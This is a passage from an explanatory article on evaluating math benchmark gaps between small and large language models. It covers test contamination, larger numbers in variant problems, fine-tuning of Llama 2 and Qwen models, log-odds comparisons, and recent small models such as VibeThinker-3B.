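Several exceptions suggest that copied test problems are only part of the explanation. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test problems the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Llemma's training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but its score hardly dropped. Developers could also have raised their GSM8K scores indirectly, by training on very similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that did best on the test.

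The researchers kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025. If they did, it cannot serve as an unseen test for models trained since then.

### Do leaked problems help every size equally?

A memorized answer helps only on a problem that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model can solve a share *s* of the problems and has memorized the answers to a random share *m*, its score is

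*s* + *m*(1 − *s*).

Suppose a small model can solve 45% of the problems and a large one 80%, and both have memorized 10% of the answers. The small model gains 5.5 points and the large one 2, so memorization narrows the gap. But a larger model may memorize more. If the large model has memorized 25% of the answers, it gains 5 points, and the gap barely changes.

The full GSM1k results allow a check of this within model families. The table shows the larger model's lead on each test. The last column repeats the comparison with a prompt whose solved examples did not come from GSM8K.

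| Models | Lead on GSM8K (points) | Lead on GSM1k (points) | Change | Change with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 41.1 | 42.8 | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 31.5 | 35.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Xwin-Math, 7B and 70B | 25.4 | 28.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Yi Chat, 6B and 34B | 24.8 | 29.3 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 33.4 | 30.6 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| CodeLlama, 7B and 70B | 35.2 | 32.1 | −3.1 | −0.9 |

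In four of the six families, the larger model's lead was greater on the new problems than on GSM8K, as we would expect if leaked or very similar problems had helped the smaller model more on GSM8K. In Gemma and CodeLlama, the lead shrank. Each change has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so no single row is conclusive. Results from the two prompts are similar, but both prompts used the same problems, so neither result independently confirms the other.

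Even the largest of these changes is small compared with the gaps themselves. Contamination may have narrowed the gap between Llama 3 8B and 70B on GSM8K by a few points, but it didn't create the gap, since the 70B model leads by almost 36 points on unseen problems.

Recent evidence on how this effect varies with model size is limited and points in a different direction. In 2026, Długosz and colleagues tested models on 100 GSM8K problems and 5,000 variants with new names and numbers. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models scored lower on the variants by 0.2 points at 2B, 3.4 at 9B and 2.4 at 27B, but none of the drops was statistically significant. The 27B model led the 2B model by 48.0 points on the originals and 45.8 on the variants. An evaluator therefore can't assume that contamination always favors the smaller model, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

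### Changing the numbers

The variants came from GSM-Symbolic, a test by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

The reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues weakens that conclusion. They found eight significant changes, but after they corrected for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

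The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Phi-2 wrote its solutions as Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up the variants about as well as the originals, but had trouble doing the arithmetic with the new numbers.

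Shrestha and colleagues studied the effect of larger numbers more directly with GSM-Ranges. They also began with 100 GSM8K problems and wrote 5,000 variants for each of six ranges. The new numbers had as many digits as the old ones in the lowest range and were between one and ten million in the highest. When a problem involved multiplication, the researchers enlarged only one of the numbers being multiplied to keep the answer manageable.

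For each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into Python. If running the code gave the correct answer, the researchers attributed the mistake to arithmetic or a miscopied number. Otherwise, they classified it as a logical error. A manual check of 200 classifications found 197 correct.

| Model and range | Correct (%) | Logical errors (%) | Arithmetic or copying errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
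| Gemma 2 2B, lowest | 72.1 | 24.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, highest | 24.3 | 38.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, lowest | 83.6 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, highest | 11.8 | 19.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, lowest | 94.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, highest | 73.7 | 9.9 | 16.4 |

The gap between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B grew from 11 points to 62, but the difference in their logical error rates was 9.5 points at both levels. All the growth came from arithmetic and copying errors. The choice of numbers in a test can therefore greatly widen the gap between two models without changing the gap in their reasoning. These models belong to different families, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

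Logical errors became more common for most of the models as the numbers got larger, even though the problems needed the same reasoning. Gemma 2 2B had the largest increase, at 14 points. But when given 48 attempts at each of 100 problems, it produced correct reasoning at least once for 92 of them with numbers in the lowest range and 94 with numbers in the highest. The larger numbers seem to have made the model less reliable at this reasoning rather than incapable of it.

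An evaluator who wants to compare reasoning should keep the numbers small or let both models use a calculator. Someone who will use the models for accounting without a calculator has good reason to test them on large numbers.

### When the smaller model wins at basic arithmetic

Srivastava and colleagues generated new problems for each test run, so no model could have memorized them. Their 14 tasks include sorting, adding, multiplying, finding a median and counting even numbers. Most use lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

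| Qwen3 model | Accuracy (%) | Followed the instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0 | 83.9 |
| 1.7B | 70.2 | 86.5 |
| 4B | 81.9 | 91.6 |
| 8B | 82.1 | 91.6 |
| 14B | 86.5 | 99.3 |
| 32B | 84.1 | 93.1 |

The 14B model's 2.4-point lead over the 32B model is smaller than the standard deviation Srivastava and colleagues report for either score, so chance could explain it. They instead interpret the lead as a sign that more parameters can make performance worse.

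The 32B model also followed the instructions less often, by about six percentage points. The marking program looked for answers elsewhere when the required box had none, so a badly formatted response could still get credit. But if the program missed the answer in just half of the 32B model's extra badly formatted responses, that would be enough to explain the 14B model's lead.

The researchers also found that Qwen2.5 models with more than 95% on GSM8K scored below 75% on these tasks. They suggest that the models rely on memorized shortcuts, but the number of steps could also explain the drop. The individual operations are easier than those in many GSM8K problems, but there are far more of them. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, so a model that gets each one right 99.5% of the time would get the whole sum right only 73% of the time. Plotting accuracy against list length would help separate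 the two explanations, since independent errors would make accuracy fall at a predictable rate.

The two models' different post-training could also have contributed to the 14B model's lead.

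## How further training changes the gap

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a gap measured at release may not last. Llama 2 shows how much the gap can change, because several research groups trained its 7B, 13B and 70B models on math problems within months of its release.

### Five math fine-tunings of Llama 2

In March 2024, Li and colleagues listed the results of four other groups beside those of their own Xwin-Math models. All five groups used OpenAI's models to produce their training data. The first row shows the base models as Meta released them.

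| Training | GSM8K, 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 70B (%) | MATH, 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 28.7 | 56.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 13.5 |
| LEMA | 54.1 | 65.7 | 83.5 | 9.4 | 12.6 | 25.0 |
| WizardMath | 54.9 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| MetaMath | 66.5 | 72.3 | 82.3 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| MuggleMath | 68.4 | 74.0 | 82.3 | – | – | – |
| Xwin-Math | 82.6 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 40.6 | 44.9 | 52.8 |

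On GSM8K, the 70B model led the 7B model by 42.2 points at release, by 26.7 with WizardMath's training, by 15.8 with MetaMath's and by 8.0 with Xwin-Math's. On MATH, it led by 11.0 points at release, by 12.0 with WizardMath's training, by 6.8 with MetaMath's and by 12.2 with Xwin-Math's.

Better training could outweigh a tenfold difference in size. The 7B Xwin-Math model beat every other group's 70B model on MATH by at least 14 points, and it beat all but LEMA's on GSM8K.

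Even within a row, models of different sizes did not always get the same training. In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on 395,000 examples made by rewriting the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They updated all the weights of the 7B and 13B models but lacked the computing resources to do this at 70B. For the 70B model, they used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights, keeps them fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If the 70B model learned less this way, MetaMath's small gaps understate the benefit of size.

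The Xwin-Math models in the GSM1k study were 25.4 points apart on GSM8K, not 8.0. Zhang and colleagues probably tested an earlier release.

### Points and log-odds

WizardMath and Xwin-Math have almost the same gap on MATH in percentage points. But WizardMath's 70B model solved more than twice as many problems as its 7B model, while Xwin-Math's solved only 1.3 times as many. Log-odds capture this difference. For a score *p*, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are

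ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

For WizardMath, the odds of a correct answer are 0.107/0.893, or 0.12, at 7B and 0.29 at 70B. The ratio of these odds is 2.45, and the gap is its natural logarithm, 0.90. For Xwin-Math, the corresponding odds are 0.68 and 1.12, a ratio of 1.64 and a gap of 0.49. With 5,000 problems in the test, chance could not plausibly explain the difference between the two gaps.

| Training | GSM8K gap (points) | GSM8K gap (log-odds) | MATH gap (points) | MATH gap (log-odds) |
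|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 2.04 | 11.0 | 1.81 |
| LEMA | 29.4 | 1.46 | 15.6 | 1.17 |
| WizardMath | 26.7 | 1.29 | 12.0 | 0.90 |
| MetaMath | 15.8 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 0.38 |
| MuggleMath | 13.9 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Xwin-Math | 8.0 | 0.71 | 12.2 | 0.49 |

Every kind of further training narrowed the gap on both GSM8K and MATH when the gap is measured in log-odds. But three of the four kinds with MATH scores widened the MATH gap in percentage points, mainly because the released models scored too low to be far apart. Percentage points also make gaps near the top of the scale look small. For example, Xwin-Math's GSM8K gap is a little over half of MuggleMath's in points but almost the same in log-odds.

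The revised version of *WizardMath* (2023) uses an updated method and reports MATH scores of 43.5% for the 7B Llama 2 model and 58.6% for the 70B model. Between versions, the gap grew from 12.0 to 15.1 percentage points but shrank from 0.90 to 0.61 in log-odds.

Log-odds are not the one correct scale either, because the gap they give depends on how many easy problems the test includes. Suppose two models solve every problem on the easy half of a test and score 20% and 40% on the hard half. The gap in log-odds is 0.98 on the hard half but 0.44 on the whole test, where the models score 60% and 70%. It is safest to report the scores themselves along with any measure of the gap.

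### How Xwin-Math made its training problems

GSM8K and MATH each come with about 7,500 training problems. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B was still improving when they had used them all, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write more, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo read one training problem and wrote a new one. The new problem had to make sense in everyday life and be solvable without the original.
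2. It tried to solve the new problem and revised it if something was wrong.
3. It wrote a step-by-step solution to the final version.

This produced 960,000 problems in the style of GSM8K and 480,000 in the style of MATH. The researchers trained separate models for the two tests, so each Xwin-Math size in the table refers to two models.

The synthetic problems had no independent answer key, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.5% on MATH, so some of its solutions to the harder problems were probably wrong. Training the 7B model on them still worked almost as well as training it on real problems. After training on 7,500 examples, the model scored 49.5% on GSM8K with synthetic problems and 50.2% with real ones. On MATH, it scored 7.9% with synthetic problems and 8.4% with real ones.

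The gap between sizes also changed with the amount of training. After fine-tuning on 7,500 synthetic MATH problems, the 7B model scored 7.9% and the 70B model scored 28.9%, a gap of 21.0 points, or 1.56 in log-odds. With 480,000 problems, the gap was 12.2 points, or 0.49 in log-odds. An evaluator who stopped at 7,500 problems would have reported that fine-tuning nearly doubled the released models' 11-point gap.

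Li and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to reliability, since the model's best-of-256 results barely changed. They also used the *p<sup>n</sup>* formula for multi-step problems to estimate the model's accuracy on each step of a GSM8K solution. The estimate rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. On a five-step problem, that would raise the success rate from 31% to 74%. The formula fitted short problems better than long ones, on which the model did worse than predicted. Training on more long solutions improved its results on long problems.

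In their analysis, calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors. But they counted mistakes about how quantities relate to each other as calculation errors, and many people would call those reasoning errors.

The largest training run, for the 70B model on 960,000 examples, took 1,900 GPU-hours, not counting the work of generating the examples with GPT-4 Turbo. Meta had used about 1.7 million GPU-hours, on older hardware, to pre-train that model.

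### A 3B model with the scores of a 671B model

The Llama 2 groups mostly brought small models closer to larger ones that had the same training. More recent work compares small models with far larger ones that had different training. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3B model from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo that scores 94.3% on AIME 2026.

They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 2024 base model for programming. Its post-training had four parts:

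- **Learning from solutions.** The model first trained on solutions by stronger models to problems in mathematics, programming, science and other areas. It then trained on a harder subset, limited to solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and to problems that an earlier 1.5B model had failed at least six times out of eight.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practiced on problems with checkable answers, first in mathematics, then in programming and science. A later stage of the math training gave slightly more reward to shorter correct solutions.
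- **Self-distillation.** The researchers collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and trained a single model on them. They favored solutions that this model still found improbable.
- **Instruction training.** A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following requests about format and content.

The reinforcement learning concentrated on problems that the model solved about half the time. Each problem had a weight of

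exp(−γ*D*),

where *D* measures how far the share of correct attempts is from one half, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. Problems that the model always or never solves teach it little, because there is no contrast between good and bad attempts.

The table lists VibeThinker-3B alongside two other small models and three very large ones. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level problems, OJBench has programming contest problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

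| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) | OJBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 41.0 | 28.7 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 78.3 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 93.3 | 81.8 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

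On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B scores 53 points higher than SmolLM3, the other 3B model, and is level with the 671B model. An evaluator who had tested only SmolLM3 might have concluded that a 3B model was too small for this exam.

The comparison with the large models is rougher. Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the other models' scores come from reports and leaderboards, not from one shared test setup. The setup can affect scores a lot. Taşaltı and colleagues measured 75.4% for Qwen3.5-4B on the same exam, almost nine points below the figure here. AIME also has only 30 problems, and the best models solve nearly all of them. On the harder tests in the table, VibeThinker-3B trails all three large models, by 2 to 6 points on IMO-AnswerBench and by 10 to 16 on OJBench.

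Xu and colleagues also report 97.1% on AIME 2026 with a procedure that makes 32 attempts at each problem. The model picks out five important claims in each attempt and gives more weight to answers whose claims it judges to be true. Raschka separates this figure from the ordinary score because the procedure takes much more computation.

Leaked problems are unlikely to explain the result. The base model is older than the exam, and the researchers removed training texts that shared word sequences with the tests, although reworded copies could have remained. They also tested the model on 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, shortly before they published. Its programs passed on 123 of 128 first attempts, one more than GPT-5.2's.

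None of the large models had VibeThinker's training, and Xu and colleagues did not apply it to a larger model. The result therefore shows that a 3B model can reach this level, but not that size no longer matters. A 32B model with the same training might score even higher on olympiad problems.

The researchers suggest that reasoning can fit into few parameters while broad knowledge needs many, citing VibeThinker's weaker score on GPQA-Diamond. But Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scores 6 points higher on that test and far lower on mathematics, so the choice of training could explain part of the weakness. Raschka notes that the report doesn't include controlled experiments for every training stage, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

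### One recipe at two sizes

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it applies the same training to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, teaching both to write proofs in Lean.

An existing 32B prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, wrote the proofs for the first stage of training, and the researchers kept about 800,000 that passed Lean's check. The models trained on easy problems first and hard ones last, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs. Finally, another model altered the theorems, for example by simplifying or generalizing them, and each prover trained on its own proofs of the altered theorems. Lean did not check most of these proofs, but 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 were valid.

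Leang and colleagues emphasize that the 4B model beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671B parameters, by 86.1% to 82.4% on MiniF2F, a test of 244 competition problems with 32 attempts allowed at each. The lead amounts to nine problems. DeepSeek's score comes from its developers' paper, while Leang and colleagues used a version of the test with several faulty problems corrected. If DeepSeek's model was tested on the uncorrected version, part of the lead could come from those corrections. The two models were also trained differently.

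Pythagoras-Prover-32B is a better comparison for the 4B model, and it scored 89.8%.

| Stage of training | 4B (%) | 32B (%) | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 79.1 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 0.33 |
| After all stages | 86.1 | 89.8 | 3.7 | 0.35 |

The later stages raised both models' scores and narrowed the gap slightly in points but not in log-odds, so these results give no evidence that extra training helped the small model more. With only 244 problems, neither gap can be measured precisely. The test also leaves little room for a difference, because both Pythagoras provers and both sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 83% of the problems.

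The 4B and 32B Qwen3 models had different post-training before this project began, and in the last stage each learned from its own proofs, so they aren't perfectly matched. Still, comparing them suggests that the larger model keeps a modest lead when both have much the same training, which the comparison with DeepSeek's model can't show.

### When hard problems teach a small model little

Other researchers have found that further training soon stops helping small models. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (April 2026), Yadav, Yadav and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH with reinforcement learning. They trained one version of each size on all five difficulty levels and another on only the easiest three.

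| Qwen2.5 model | Trained on levels 1–3 (%) | Trained on all levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5B | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3B | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The hard problems did not help any of the models and may have hurt the smaller two. The difference for the 1.5B model is small enough to be chance on a test of 2,680 problems. To check whether the shorter training alone explained the results, the researchers also trained the 1.5B model on a random sample of problems from all levels, equal in number to the easy set. This version did worse than either of the 1.5B versions in the table.

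Responses without a readable answer became more common as the test problems got harder. For the 1.5B model, they made up 3% to 8% of responses on the first four levels and 18% on the fifth. For the 0.5B model, the share rose from 13% on the easiest level to 20% on the hardest, and for the 3B model it reached 13%.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that models of this size have a "capacity boundary" that better training methods cannot overcome. Their results fit a narrower explanation. The model made four attempts at each training problem, and training rewarded the better ones. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all four attempts fail in 81% of cases, leaving it no correct solution to learn from. At a success rate of 30%, all four fail in only 24% of cases.

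The researchers also limited responses to 768 tokens, while VibeThinker's reinforcement learning allowed about 85 times as many. The 768-token limit could have caused some of the missing answers and some of the failures on hard problems.

VibeThinker-3B is strong evidence against a fixed boundary at 3B. It belongs to the same generation of Qwen models as those in the April study, and its developers deliberately used hard problems. Both projects trained their models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, but VibeThinker-3B received more of this training. The April study made one pass through a fifth of its MATH training problems. VibeThinker's developers made five passes through a broad collection of solutions by stronger models, then two more through the long and difficult ones. This may have left their model better able to find correct solutions on its own. For reinforcement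 learning, they dropped the problems that the model never solved. The April study therefore shows the limits of one inexpensive method, and it acknowledges that results might differ with millions of synthetic examples.

### Do the gains carry over to other problems?

A small model can catch up to a larger one on one test without catching up in mathematics generally. Li and colleagues found that Xwin-Math models trained only on GSM8K-style problems did considerably worse on MATH, while those trained on MATH-style problems did fairly well on GSM8K.

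| Training of Xwin-Math 70B | Exam score (%) |
|---|---|
| 480,000 GSM8K-style problems | 22 |
| 480,000 MATH-style problems | 59 |
| 240,000 of each | 65 |

The exam has only 33 problems, so the difference between 59% and 65% means little, but the gap between 22% and 59% is too large to ignore. Even a 70B model got little general benefit from training on a very large number of grade-school problems. This seems to happen more often with small models. Instruction tuning helped them much less on the chained problems of Compositional GSM than their GSM8K scores suggested.

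Yadav and colleagues found a contrary result when they tested their models on the MATH problems with numerical answers. At 1.5B, the model trained on GSM8K scored 44.6%, against 39.0% for the one trained on all levels of MATH. At 3B, the scores were 54.1% and 51.2%. However, the GSM8K models also went through their data twice instead of once and had a learning rate more than three times as high.

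They report the opposite for the 0.5B model, with scores of 16.3% after GSM8K training and 20.2% after MATH training. They infer that very small models need practice on the same kind of problem as the test. Their detailed results don't fit this, because the GSM8K-trained model scored higher in 14 of the 20 combinations of subject and difficulty and lower in four.

VibeThinker's gains extended beyond one exam to programming and following instructions. But Raschka notes that the developers recommend the model for problems with checkable answers and did not train it to use tools or work as a programming agent. Someone who chose it over a larger model because of its AIME score could be disappointed by its performance on other tasks.

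### Claims about models that others can retrain

Claims about what a small model cannot do can quickly go out of date. Llama 2 7B solved 2.5% of MATH at release. The revised *WizardMath* paper lists Skywork-Math, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further from Meta's published weights, at 47.7%, more than three times the score of the released 70B model.

Llama 2 7B solved 2.5% of MATH with four examples in the prompt and one attempt per problem, and that result is still true. An evaluator who said the model can't solve competition problems would have been wrong within months, because that claim is also a prediction about what other people will do with the weights.

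One successful training run is enough to show that a model of a given size can learn a skill, but a failed run shows only that one method did not work, as the April study and VibeThinker-3B illustrate. To support a claim that a small model cannot learn a skill, an evaluator should try several kinds of training, including one with extensive practice on complete solutions, and report how much data and computation each used. If the claim is about size, the evaluator should also give the larger model the same training and test both models on problems unlike those they practiced on.

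A model's success after further training does not show whether it already had the ability. Li and colleagues think that Llama 2 7B already had the ability but lacked reliability. VibeThinker-3B was trained on a large collection of solutions by stronger models and may have learned methods that its base model lacked. The difference matters for explaining the original failures, but it matters much less to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, since users could end up with a capable model either way.

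How much to discount a claim that a small model can't do something also depends on the skill. Mathematics is unusually easy to train because programs can check the answers and stronger models can write as many solutions as needed. A small model's weakness may last longer in skills that lack both. But retraining isn't always necessary, since the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B stopped many of its loops without it.
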